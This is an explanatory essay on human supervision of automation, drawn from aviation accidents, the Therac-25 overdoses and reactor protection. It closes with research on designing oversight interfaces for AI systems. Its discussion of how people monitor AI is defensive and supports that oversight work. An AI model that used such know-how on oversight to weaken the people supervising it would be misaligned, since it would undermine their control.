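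The Independent's *Airbus crash report points to human error* (1994) reports that the investigators' interim findings included a mistaken altitude setting, the crew's failure to identify the autopilot's mode, and the missing limit on pitch. The captain was Airbus's chief test pilot, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. The crew could see the nose rising, but not that the autopilot would keep raising it. A display showing the autopilot's target climb rate of 6,000 feet a minute beside the 2,000 that the aircraft could manage would have shown them this in time to act.

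Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots of highly automated airliners, explained in 1995 why mode errors were becoming harder to catch. In older devices, only the operator changes the mode, so a mode error is a wrong action, such as entering 33 in the wrong mode. In newer systems, the mode can also change when the aircraft reaches a target or a protective function activates. The operator may take no wrong action and still fail to stop something the machine has started by itself. Strasbourg probably involved the older kind of error, and Toulouse involved the newer kind.

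The year before, Sarter and Woods had published a simulator study of twenty experienced airline pilots. The pilots handled routine tasks well, but many had gaps in their knowledge of how the modes behaved in unusual situations with little time. Such situations rarely arise on ordinary flights, so the pilots could not have learned this there. Sarter and Woods wanted designers to make mode changes more noticeable and to show what the automation would do next. They also questioned why there had to be so many modes. Airlines and manufacturers have reasons to keep each mode because it makes a particular task convenient, and the problems appear only when somebody loses track of the modes.

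### Malfunction 54

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-rays require a far stronger electron beam, which has to strike a metal target before it reaches the patient. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed the letter for X-rays by mistake, saw the error and corrected it within a few seconds. Because of a software fault, this quick correction left the machine set for the strong beam with no target in the way. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. A technician from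 the manufacturer later testified that the message meant the dose had been either too high or too low.

These two possibilities call for opposite responses. The screen also showed a dose much lower than the one prescribed, because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she had often done after harmless stops, and the patient received a second overdose. He died five months later. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days the machine stopped about 40 times for low dose rates. The operator at Tyler had also been told in training that the many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

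Fox wanted a medical program to show the reasons behind its advice. The Therac-25 did not even show whether it had stopped because of too much radiation or too little. A clear message would not have prevented the first overdose, which took less than a second, but it might have prevented the second overdose and the death of another patient at the same clinic three weeks later, after the same operator had seen the same message. To prevent the first overdose, the machine needed a physical interlock that blocked the strong beam whenever the target was out of place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits of this kind, but the designers of the Therac-25 relied on software instead.

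### Pilot against autopilot at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. He accidentally triggered the lever for a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The engines gained power and the aircraft rose above its path. The crew then switched on the autopilot while the go-around mode was still active, and the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend.

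Two surfaces on the tail move the nose up or down. The wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged flaps at the back of the horizontal stabiliser. The autopilot could also tilt the whole stabiliser, which has more effect. The harder the first officer pushed the wheel to lower the nose, the further the autopilot tilted the stabiliser to raise it, until the stabiliser could go no further. Inagaki explains that the pilot and the autopilot were each treating the other's input as a disturbance to cancel.

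The Japanese government's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reported in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) that nothing actively warned the crew that the two surfaces were in conflict. The nose kept rising, and a protective function added engine power, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and decided to climb away after all, but the aircraft rose too steeply, stalled and crashed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) recorded 7 survivors among the 271 people on board.

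The pilots had final authority and could have disconnected the autopilot with a switch. But pushing on the wheel, the most natural way to overrule it, made things worse. The flight manual warned that pushing would not cancel the autopilot's commands to the stabiliser, but the commission found the manual's descriptions unclear and concluded that the crew had not properly understood how an override worked. Billings preferred soft limits, which pilots can overcome by force. This accident shows that a control that gives way to the pilot's force must also stop working against it.

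Airbus had already designed a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. It had classed the change as recommended, and China Airlines had not yet made it on this aircraft. After the accident, regulators made it compulsory. The NTSB asked for pressure on the controls to disconnect the autopilot at any height and in any mode, and for a clear signal whenever the stabiliser moved. But if pressure could disconnect the autopilot at any height, an accidental nudge close to the ground could switch it off during an automatic landing.

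The Japanese commission recommended better training but expected its effect to be limited, because people think less well in an emergency and pilots rarely use these functions on ordinary flights. It therefore also asked the French authorities and Airbus to review the design, taking into account how crews behave under stress.

### A silent autopilot and Norman's diagnosis

The fifth accident is the dive of the China Airlines 747 near San Francisco in 1985. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the minutes before the dive from the flight recorder. The outer right engine failed to regain power at about 10:11. The uneven thrust began to turn the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the left, which it could do up to a limit of about 22 degrees. For the first minute and a half, 6 to 10 degrees was enough.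 Then the engine stopped producing thrust altogether, the aircraft slowed, and the autopilot had to turn the wheel further. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, three minutes and 40 seconds after the trouble began, the wheel was at 22.9 degrees and the autopilot could not turn it any further.

For most of that time the wings stayed nearly level, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. The only signs in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse were the falling airspeed, which the captain was watching closely, and the turning wheel, which pilots do not normally scan and which he was not holding. Near the end, the artificial horizon did show the aircraft banking, but the bank had passed 45 degrees before he looked. A dial showing how much of its available control the autopilot was using would have read about a quarter to a half at first, then climbed to full.

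The captain had also departed from his training, which was to disconnect the autopilot when an engine failed and correct the turn with the rudder. Crews on two earlier flights had coped with the same engine losing power.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman nevertheless made the silent autopilot his first example of a general fault in design. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper for the Royal Society in London, Norman (1989) argued that too little feedback caused such accidents, though people blamed too much automation. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have remarked that he was having to correct more and more, and wondered aloud why, whereas the autopilot made the same corrections silently.

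To show that the problem could arise without automation, Norman described a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated, and possibly already dead, because the captain hardly ever answered him. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. In a third case, a flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel gauge reading, which led the captain to notice that the wheel had turned to one side. The autopilot was compensating for a large fuel leak.

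These cases support Norman's claim that silence from a machine or a person is dangerous, but they support his thought experiment less well. The captain on Cape Cod was human but gave no feedback, so handing control to a person helps only if the crew members talk to each other. On the 747, the first officer did warn the captain that the speed was falling and later that the aircraft was banking, but the second warning came when the roll was well under way. Norman planned to test the thought experiment formally. In an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, in which Norman took part, the flight engineer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident.

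Norman thought designers neglected feedback because automation can work without it. An autopilot can fly the aircraft without telling anyone what it is doing, so the designer's task seems complete once it does. He described the automation of the time as having an intermediate level of intelligence, enough to take over the routine work but too little to handle every abnormality or to keep people informed. He thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more so. Norman later restated the danger for self-driving cars, arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it become complacent.

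Norman accepted that any competent programmer could write an alarm for a turned control wheel or a leaking tank, but the next accident would involve some other quantity. Adding an alarm for each one would fill the cockpit with buzzers that crews learn to ignore. He wanted something like the conversation of a good crew, in which people mention only what is unusual. That would take a program that could monitor its own behaviour and judge what was worth mentioning, and he admitted that nobody knew how to build one.

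### Displaying the process itself

In 1992, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out the theory of ecological interface design, which they proposed as a way to show people unforeseen problems without such a program. An ordinary control-room display shows each measurement separately, so the operator has to know how the measurements should be related. An ecological display also shows the relations, such as conservation of mass and energy, in a form people can see at a glance. Rasmussen had earlier suggested displaying a plant's mass and energy balances, and the new theory made this the basis of the whole interface.

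The theory rests on two ideas. The first is to describe the plant at several levels, from its purpose, through its mass and energy balances and the functions of its equipment, down to individual pumps and valves. Operators can then trace a problem from an unmet goal to the part responsible. The second is Rasmussen's distinction between three ways people control things: by practised skill, by following rules prompted by familiar signs, and by reasoning from knowledge. The display should support all three without forcing people to reason slowly about what they could recognise at a glance.

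If water flows into a tank at 10 litres a second and out at 7, the tank should gain 3 litres a second. The display draws the two flows as bars, one above the other, and joins their ends with a line whose slope shows how fast the level should be rising. If the tank is instead losing 1 litre a second, the line's slope doesn't match the falling level, and the operator can see that 4 litres a second are going somewhere else.

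Vicente and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated plant in which two tanks supplied heated water. In the longest experiment, six people ran the plant almost daily for six months. Half had a display that showed only the equipment, and half had an "ecological" display that also showed the balances. In normal operation the two groups were about equally fast on average, but the group with the equipment-only display was less consistent. When the experimenters introduced faults, the group with the ecological display generally detected and diagnosed them better.

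Six people are too few to settle much, and the physics of two tanks is simpler than that of a reactor. The theory also needs qualifying, because the ecological display gave people a deeper understanding only if they thought about what it showed. Those who merely learned to respond to its shapes did no better than people with the ordinary display. Even the best display therefore does not cure the passive supervision Bainbridge described.

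An ecological display also depends on its sensors, and at Three Mile Island a misleading reading would have produced a misleading picture. The approach suits processes that obey known physical laws. It is harder to apply to medical diagnosis, where no equation determines how the symptoms combine. Such a display also shows more about the process than about the automation. A drawing of the ground ahead could have warned the crew at Strasbourg without requiring them to interpret a mode. At Toulouse, a display of speed and thrust would have shown the danger, but the crew also needed to know what the autopilot was about to do.

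### Electronic crew members

Other engineers tried to build something like Norman's talkative first officer. The US military's Pilot's Associate programme, which began in 1985, aimed to create an "electronic crewmember", a set of expert systems that would assess the situation, plan and manage the displays. Taylor and Reising trace the idea partly to the robot R2D2 in *Star Wars*. France, Britain and Germany had similar projects. At two meetings in Britain in 1987, listeners asked American speakers whether the pilot would always be in charge, whether pilot and program could be called a team, and why anyone needed a pilot at all. These questions led to three workshops, each with a question as its title: whether human and electronic crew could work together (1988), whether the team was maturing (1990) and whether anyone could trust it (1994).

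Group Captain G. A. Miller of the British Ministry of Defence opened the 1994 workshop in Cambridge by explaining why better displays alone would not be enough. Designers had integrated the Jaguar aircraft's original navigation and attack system so poorly that people thought it had contributed to several fatal accidents, and a satisfactory upgrade took almost ten years. But even well-integrated equipment could overwhelm a crew, so Miller wanted future systems to share the intellectual work. He thought it was easy to decide who should be in command, because computers could not match human ingenuity in unexpected situations and aircrew therefore had to lead.

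A program that shares work with a pilot has to infer what the pilot is trying to do. CASSY, a German cockpit assistant described at the workshop, compared the pilot's actions with a model of how a pilot would normally fly the plan. When the two differed, it tried to determine whether the pilot had made a mistake, so that it should give a warning, or had deliberately changed the plan, so that it should adapt. At Nagoya, such a program might have recognised from the crew pushing the nose down that they did not want to go around. It might equally have inferred from the go-around lever that they did, and told them to climb.

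Human-factors specialists at the workshop believed that the technology for the planned displays and decision aids already existed. The engineers who built the automation replied that many of the components existed, but that nobody had combined them and that it was unclear whether the combined system would run fast enough.

### A second system to supervise

An intelligent interface of this sort is itself automation, so the five requirements apply to it too. The crew need to know what it has inferred about them, what it will do next, why, how to correct it and when it can't handle a situation. The designers of the US Army's later Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate accepted this and gave helicopter crews a small panel showing which task the program had inferred each person was doing, with buttons to correct it.

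The extra supervision matters most when the program can remove information from the display. If it hides a fuel gauge because it infers that the pilots are busy with a threat, they may not know that anything is missing. The students in Skitka's experiment missed many of the events that their aid failed to announce, and an intelligent display could cause similar omissions. A program that only adds remarks is safer because the crew still have all their original information when it fails, although they may have stopped checking the instruments.

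An intelligent interface creates a second system to supervise, but this need not lead to an endless series of supervisors. A dial showing how much of its control the autopilot is using works without a model of what the pilot wants, and a mechanic can test it in a few minutes. Such an interface is useful whenever the part that informs the operator is much simpler than the part it reports on. Norman's general-purpose commentator does not meet this condition, since a program able to recognise any abnormality in an aircraft might be harder to verify than the autopilot. The same reasoning favours ecological displays, which use a few well-known equations.

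### Designing screens for people who oversee AI

AI systems that produce text usually have no balance of mass or energy to display, and researchers have begun to study what the overseer's screen should show instead. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped the course's 159 students with their exercises. Each tutor read at least five of its conversations a week and wrote comments on how it should have behaved.

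After two months, the researchers changed the tutors' interface. Tutors could now filter the conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with colleagues, send messages to students and receive comments on their own reviews. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' comments, so that the tutors could see their comments have some effect. In workshops and questionnaires, they asked the tutors whether the work was stimulating, gave them a sense of mastery, left them free to choose how to do it, connected them with other people and was tolerable.

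The tutors liked the filter and the sharing most. Ratings for mastery rose for seven of the eight after the changes, but all eight still doubted whether their comments made any difference. The ratings are weak evidence because the study had so few people, no comparison group and only about three weeks on the new interface. The study also did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so it cannot show whether the changes made oversight safer. The paper argues that tedious work is itself a cause of poor oversight, which is plausible given the research on vigilance. But a pleasant interface could still let serious errors through.

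Operators must also be able to see what their intervention has done. The older list of requirements leaves this out, but the doubts about impact point to the need for it. The first officer at Nagoya pushed on the wheel without seeing that the stabiliser was moving the other way, and the tutors sent in comments without seeing whether the assistant changed. An aircraft can at least report the position of its stabiliser at once, whereas the tutors' comments went into a single revision, weeks after they had written many of them.

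The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, about what the assistant should have done. They had no agreed standard of good teaching to judge the conversations against, whereas a pilot on approach can compare the aircraft's position with a known correct path. A screen can display such a standard and show where reviewers disagree, but Faas and colleagues conclude that the people who run the system have to decide what it is.

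## When the machine should act without waiting for a person

Better displays shorten the time an operator needs, but some hazards develop faster than anyone can read a display. Safety engineers have long left such hazards to machines. When the instruments in a nuclear reactor detect a dangerous condition, the protection system shuts the reactor down automatically. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, the control rods are fully inside the core within a few seconds.

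One automatic shutdown in boiling-water reactors shows how little a person's approval would add. Water-driven pistons move the control rods, and a tank collects the water they push out. If the tank were full, the rods might not go in, so the reactor shuts down when too much water has collected there, while the tank still has room for the water from the pistons. An operator who had to approve this shutdown would see a core running normally and a tank filling up, and might well decide to wait.

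### Thirty minutes without an operator

ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, calls for designs that need no human action for about 30 minutes after a fast-developing fault. Designers must therefore provide, for example, enough cooling water to last that long. The figure rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when many alarms are sounding and they do not yet understand the situation. It does not come from a study of how quickly operators respond.

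As at Sizewell B, operators may add protection during this period but not remove it. They can start a safety system before the automatic signal does, and they can step in if the equipment fails. The operators at Three Mile Island removed protection when they cut back the emergency injection.

The regulator allows exceptions where the reasoning behind the rule does not apply. For example, a crane driver moving a load may be able to react to a fault much sooner, because the driver is already following the task, there are few possible faults, and the right response is always to stop.

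The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 is usually cited to show the danger of letting people disable protection, but it also shows the danger of giving authority to a protection system that does not work. To run a turbine test, the operators had blocked the signal that would have shut the reactor down when the test began. In 1992, however, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their account of the accident and put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. Inserting the control rods at first raised the power in the lower part of the core, and the final surge came after an operator pressed the shutdown button. An automatic shutdown in the same conditions might have had the same effect.

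Nuclear engineers deal with that danger mainly by adding more machinery, such as Sizewell B's hard-wired backup. According to the IAEA's *Criteria for diverse actuation systems for nuclear power plants* (2018), plants often have a second system of a different kind in case a single cause disables the first. It also helps that a reactor has a fairly safe state to go to, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

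### Moving tasks between person and machine

A reactor's designers permanently assign certain actions to the machine, whereas adaptive automation moves tasks between person and machine during operation. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, traces the idea to a project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, funded by the US Air Force, that began at the University of Illinois in 1974. The researchers, including William Rouse, at first focused mostly on getting the technology to work. They then found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting actions. Rouse concluded that either could do many tasks acceptably, so each task did not have to be permanently assigned to one of them.

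A transfer counts as adaptive only if it follows a rule about safety, performance or workload. If a controller sends an aircraft to a runway that has no equipment for automatic landing, the pilots have to switch off the autopilot and fly by hand, probably when they are already busy. This transfer is not adaptive, because it adds to their workload. Researchers have proposed three kinds of trigger for adaptive transfers.

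| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A critical event | A missile is approaching a ship | Takes no account of how busy this particular operator is |
| A measurement of the operator | Heart rate, pupil size or errors in the task | Sensors can overreact to small changes, and some people dislike being monitored |
| A model of the operator | A prediction that two tasks will compete for the same kind of attention | The model may not fit the person |

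Mark Scerbo surveyed the field in 1996, and he and his colleagues later pointed out another problem with measuring performance: help may already be late by the time the figures show that a person is struggling.

Whatever triggers the transfer of control, designers have to decide who may approve it. In a 1992 report for the US Navy, Parasuraman and colleagues described several answers. Under "emergency logic", the computer takes over without anyone's consent. Under "executive logic", it prepares the action and a person approves the final step. The Aegis air-defence system on American warships had a mode of each kind. In one, the computer prepared the weapon and the operator pressed the fire button. In the other, the system defended the ship without waiting for the operator, who might not be able to act in time.

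In 1988, Rouse gave the main argument for letting the computer start the transfer. When people most need an aid, they "will have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid", so being able to ask for help is least useful then. Someone with enough time to instruct and monitor the computer could probably do the task without it.

Experiments partly supported this argument. In 1991, Hancock and colleagues had people track a target while managing other tasks. People managed one of these, a resource task, more efficiently when they could decide whether to automate the tracking. Two years later, Hilburn and colleagues found a slight disadvantage when the computer made the decision. People in charge of the automation did well in steady conditions but less well in the conditions that Rouse had in mind. Harris and colleagues found that the computer's decision could be better when the workload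 changed abruptly, and that tired people were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to.

Frequent transfers between manual and automatic control also cause problems. When Scallen and colleagues switched a tracking task between the two every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, very short cycles disrupted performance. A trigger that reacts to every small change in heart rate could produce such cycles.

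The best arrangement can also depend on what the designers want to improve. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of the emergency procedure for a broken steam-generator tube, in which a valve has to be closed to stop coolant flowing through a pipe. They compared approval, veto, and automatic action followed by a report to the operator. Veto gave the shortest average completion time, while automatic action put the least mental load on the operator. These were computer simulations with assumed failure rates for people and machines, so they are stronger evidence that speed and low mental load can conflict than of which arrangement a real control room should use.

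### Inagaki's takeoff problem

In the 1990s, Inagaki studied engine failure during takeoff. When an engine fails, the pilot must either stop on the runway or take off and make an emergency landing. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continue if it is above that speed. The crew calculate V1 for each takeoff from the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alarm, understand the situation, decide and, if stopping, begin to close the throttles.

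Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. In the model, the sensor sometimes gives a false alarm. The pilot may misjudge the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. The pilot may also hesitate, unsure whether the alarm is true. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Inagaki then compared the expected losses under different arrangements, given that the alarm had sounded.

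No fixed arrangement was best at every speed. Far below V1, the pilot should decide, because there is runway to spare and time to judge whether the alarm is real. Almost at V1, if the pilot might hesitate, the computer should decide, because a two-second hesitation at 70 metres a second uses 140 metres of runway and can turn a safe stop into an overrun. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

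Inagaki describes this as a proof that the decision should be neither fully automatic nor always the pilot's. The proof holds for the model, but it cannot show how often real pilots hesitate or real sensors are wrong.

Inagaki also showed that the pilot could keep authority throughout if the cockpit screen displayed "Abort" or "Go". The existing message, "Engine failure", meant stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot had to check the speed to interpret it. In later experiments with Takae and Moray, however, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass to the computer. A pilot who obeys "Abort" within a second exercises little judgement anyway, because the computer has already made the decision.

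Airliners already restrict the pilot's judgement during takeoff by holding back information. If an engine catches fire, the fire bell may not sound until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet, or about 25 seconds after V1. The designers decided in advance that the pilot should keep flying at that point and that an alarm would only tempt the pilot to do something else.

### When acting costs less than waiting

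A simpler calculation shows what such models compare. Suppose an alarm is true with probability *p*, and the person responds in time to a true alarm with probability *q*. A missed hazard costs *M*, and a needless action costs *F*. If the machine waits for the person, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)*M*. If it acts on every alarm, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. The machine should act when

*p*(1 − *q*)*M* > (1 − *p*)*F*.

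Suppose, using invented figures, that *p* is 0.9, *M* is 100 and *F* is 10. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × 10, or 1. If the person responds in time to 60 per cent of true alarms, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.4 × 100, or 36, and the machine should act. If the person responds in time to 99 per cent, the left-hand side is 0.9, and the decision should stay with the person. The two sides are equal when *q* is about 98.9 per cent, which is hard to achieve with only seconds to react.

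False alarms can reverse the result. If only 1 alarm in 100 is true, the right-hand side rises to 9.9, while the left-hand side can't exceed 1 even if the person never responds. The machine should then leave the decision to the person, however slow. A slow operator is a reason to give the machine authority only if the machine has a good sensor.

The formula assumes that the person never acts on a false alarm, which is too generous. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a more general test that includes the misses and false alarms of both the person and the machine. If the person also acts on a fraction *r* of false alarms, the right-hand side becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*F*. With *r* at 0.5, it falls from 1 to 0.5, and the person who responded to 99 per cent of true alarms now does worse than the machine. In this model, a person helps only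 by recognising false alarms, so someone who obeys every alarm just delays the response.

The formula also assumes that the machine's action always works and that every hazard sets off an alarm. It treats *q* as fixed, but people may respond more slowly once they know the machine will act for them, as Bainbridge's argument about lost practice suggests. It requires a numerical value for the harm of a catastrophe, and it leaves out who should be responsible for the result. The value of *p* is also least certain in situations the designers did not foresee, which is where people have the best claim to decide.

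The formula also leaves out the option of warning first and acting later. Each second that a pilot fails to respond makes a response in time less likely. As the aircraft gets closer to the ground, the prediction of a crash also becomes more certain. So *q* falls, *p* rises, and the case for automatic action is strongest at the last moment when it can still succeed.

### Terrain warning and the Cali crash

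Three aviation systems divide the work between pilot and machine differently. The enhanced ground proximity warning system only alerts the crew, and the pilot has to avoid the terrain. The system compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored terrain map and gives a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a possible collision and a stronger warning 20 to 30 seconds before.

In December 1995, a Boeing 757 with an older warning system was approaching Cali in Colombia at night. The crew were late and accepted a more direct landing, but they were too high for it. They extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft lose height, and lost track of where they were. When the warning sounded, the pilot immediately pulled up and applied full thrust, but nobody retracted the speed brakes. The aircraft hit a mountain, and 159 people died.

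Inagaki argues that the Cali crash could have been avoided if the brakes had retracted automatically, since it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and full thrust together. On this view, a machine may take a life-saving action without a command if the operator approved such actions beforehand. The Cali case is persuasive because retracting the brakes would only have completed what the pilot was already trying to do. At Nagoya, the go-around lever and the pilot's push on the wheel implied opposite intentions, so an automatic action could have opposed what the pilot wanted.

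Advance approval is also limited, because a pilot who accepts a system during training cannot consider the particular emergency in which it will act. Such approval is closer to control through design than to consent.

### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, goes further and advises the pilot to climb or descend. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, works out whether one is a threat, and gives its advice 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. If both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate their advice so that one climbs and the other descends. The pilots are supposed to respond within five seconds.

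On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs the last minute. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as the crew began to descend, their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) advised them to climb. The Boeing's TCAS advised its crew to descend, and they did.

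A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out that the advice was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend and told them the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided, and all 71 people on board died.

The crew had chosen to follow the controller instead of TCAS, but he had less information than TCAS did. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had allowed for years. He did not know that maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through by telephone. The Zurich controller also did not hear the Boeing's crew report that they were following TCAS.

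On the Sheridan and Verplank scale, TCAS only gives advice, which a pilot is free to reject. But its advice to the two pilots forms a single plan, so a pilot who does the opposite also defeats the other pilot's correct response. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the investigators described TCAS as "semi-automatic" and noted that, under its philosophy, the only procedure after an advisory is to follow it.

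The rules at the time did not make this clear. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board missed each other by about 35 feet after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS (Albright, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*).

The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS instructions even when a controller contradicts them, unless doing so is too dangerous, and never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the instruction. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003 so that TCAS takes precedence over the controller. Pilots can still refuse in an emergency, but they ordinarily fly the manoeuvre TCAS selects. In 2009 European regulators approved an autopilot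 function on the Airbus A380 that flies the manoeuvre unless the pilot disconnects it.

### A system that flies the aircraft away from the ground

The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto-GCAS, on American F-16 fighters takes control without waiting for the pilot. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not pulled up, it rolls the wings level and climbs at five times the force of gravity. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it acts at the last instant, and the pilot can override it. According to Air Combat Command, one of its design rules is that it should activate only when necessary to avoid hitting the ground. A pilot who deliberately flies low should therefore hardly notice it.

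The case for automatic action is unusually strong here. A hard turn can make a pilot pass out by draining blood from the brain, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to any warning, so *q* is zero. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. A needless activation usually causes only a brief climb, although even that could be dangerous in combat or close formation.

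The US Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, while two others died in F-16 crashes of the kind it was meant to prevent. Later, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. The system levelled the wings and began to climb, and the student woke in time to help with the recovery.

Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In December 2026, the head of its Israeli branch repeated these figures as a minimum and announced that Israel's F-16s would also get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The company had published the same totals several years earlier, so they may be out of date. They also leave out needless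 activations, and some of the conscious pilots might have recovered by themselves. The cases in which the pilot was unconscious are still strong evidence, because even a better warning could not have helped. The US Navy is also adopting the system for its Super Hornet and Growler aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### The human-centred reply

People who agree with Billings that pilots should stay in command can accept most of this record. Auto-GCAS has an override, so it resembles the soft limits that Billings preferred. It does one simple thing, for a reason every pilot understands, and otherwise does not intervene. Billings's supporters object to using it as a model for machines that take over more complicated work.

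Inagaki concedes that computers fail and that operators may have to watch closely any computer with the authority to take tasks from them. He also accepts that complicated rules for when the computer takes over will surprise people. If it takes over in one situation but not in another that looks almost the same, an operator who mistakes the second for the first will expect help that doesn't come.

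Inagaki's example is a car whose cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. When another car cuts in, the driver assumes that the system has detected it and does not brake, but the system is still following the original vehicle, so neither responds to the new car. Inagaki therefore wanted automatic systems to show what they had detected, and added a level 6.5 to the Sheridan and Verplank scale, at which the machine tells the person what it is about to do as it acts.

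Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineering professor, objects to the idea of authority passing back and forth between people and machines. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, she criticises designs in which automation "grabs the controls" and people become passive overseers. She wants people and machines to depend on each other, with explicitly coordinated roles. The Überlingen collision partly supports her argument, because the controller did not know what TCAS had advised. The BFU therefore recommended that TCAS send its advice to controllers automatically. But coordination takes time, and it could not have helped the student in Arizona, who was unconscious.

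A committee of the US National Research Council reached a compromise for air traffic control. Sheridan, who took part, later wrote that the committee favoured extensive automation for gathering and analysing information but wanted human controllers to make most of the decisions. It accepted further automation of decisions where the risk was low. Auto-GCAS does not fit this pattern, because it automates a decision when the risk is highest. The committee was considering controllers, who usually have minutes to decide, whereas a pilot diving towards the ground has seconds.

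Both sides accept automatic action when there is too little time for a person to respond, the sensor is reliable, the right action is clear and a needless action does little harm. Both also want people to set the conditions in advance and the machine to show what it is doing. Inagaki did not want machines to have authority everywhere. He warned that no single form of adaptive automation suits every kind of transport, and that designers cannot expect car drivers to understand their automation as well as trained pilots understand theirs.

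The takeoff decision is harder to agree on because a needless abort near V1 can also kill people. If *F* in the earlier example were 80 instead of 10, a pilot would need to respond in time to just over 91 per cent of true alarms to be given the decision, instead of nearly 99 per cent. Someone who favours the pilot can accept Inagaki's mathematics and dispute the figures, and there is little experience to settle them. There is even less experience with new kinds of aircraft. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, argue that the unfamiliar division of work in electric aircraft that take off vertically needs its own body of reproducible research before anyone can be confident that it is safe.

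## The same arguments in today's disputes over human oversight of AI

The European Union has passed a law that will require human oversight of many AI systems, and the heads of AI companies argue publicly about how much authority such systems should have. Some researchers now working on oversight took their ideas directly from the earlier engineers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Bainbridge and Sheridan, and bases part of its framework on a risk model that Rasmussen published in 1997. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) starts from the ten-level automation scale. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the lessons of Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby worked in both periods. Other parallels, such as those with Fox and Billings, are safer to treat as resemblances, because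 people who face similar problems often reach similar answers without reading each other's work.

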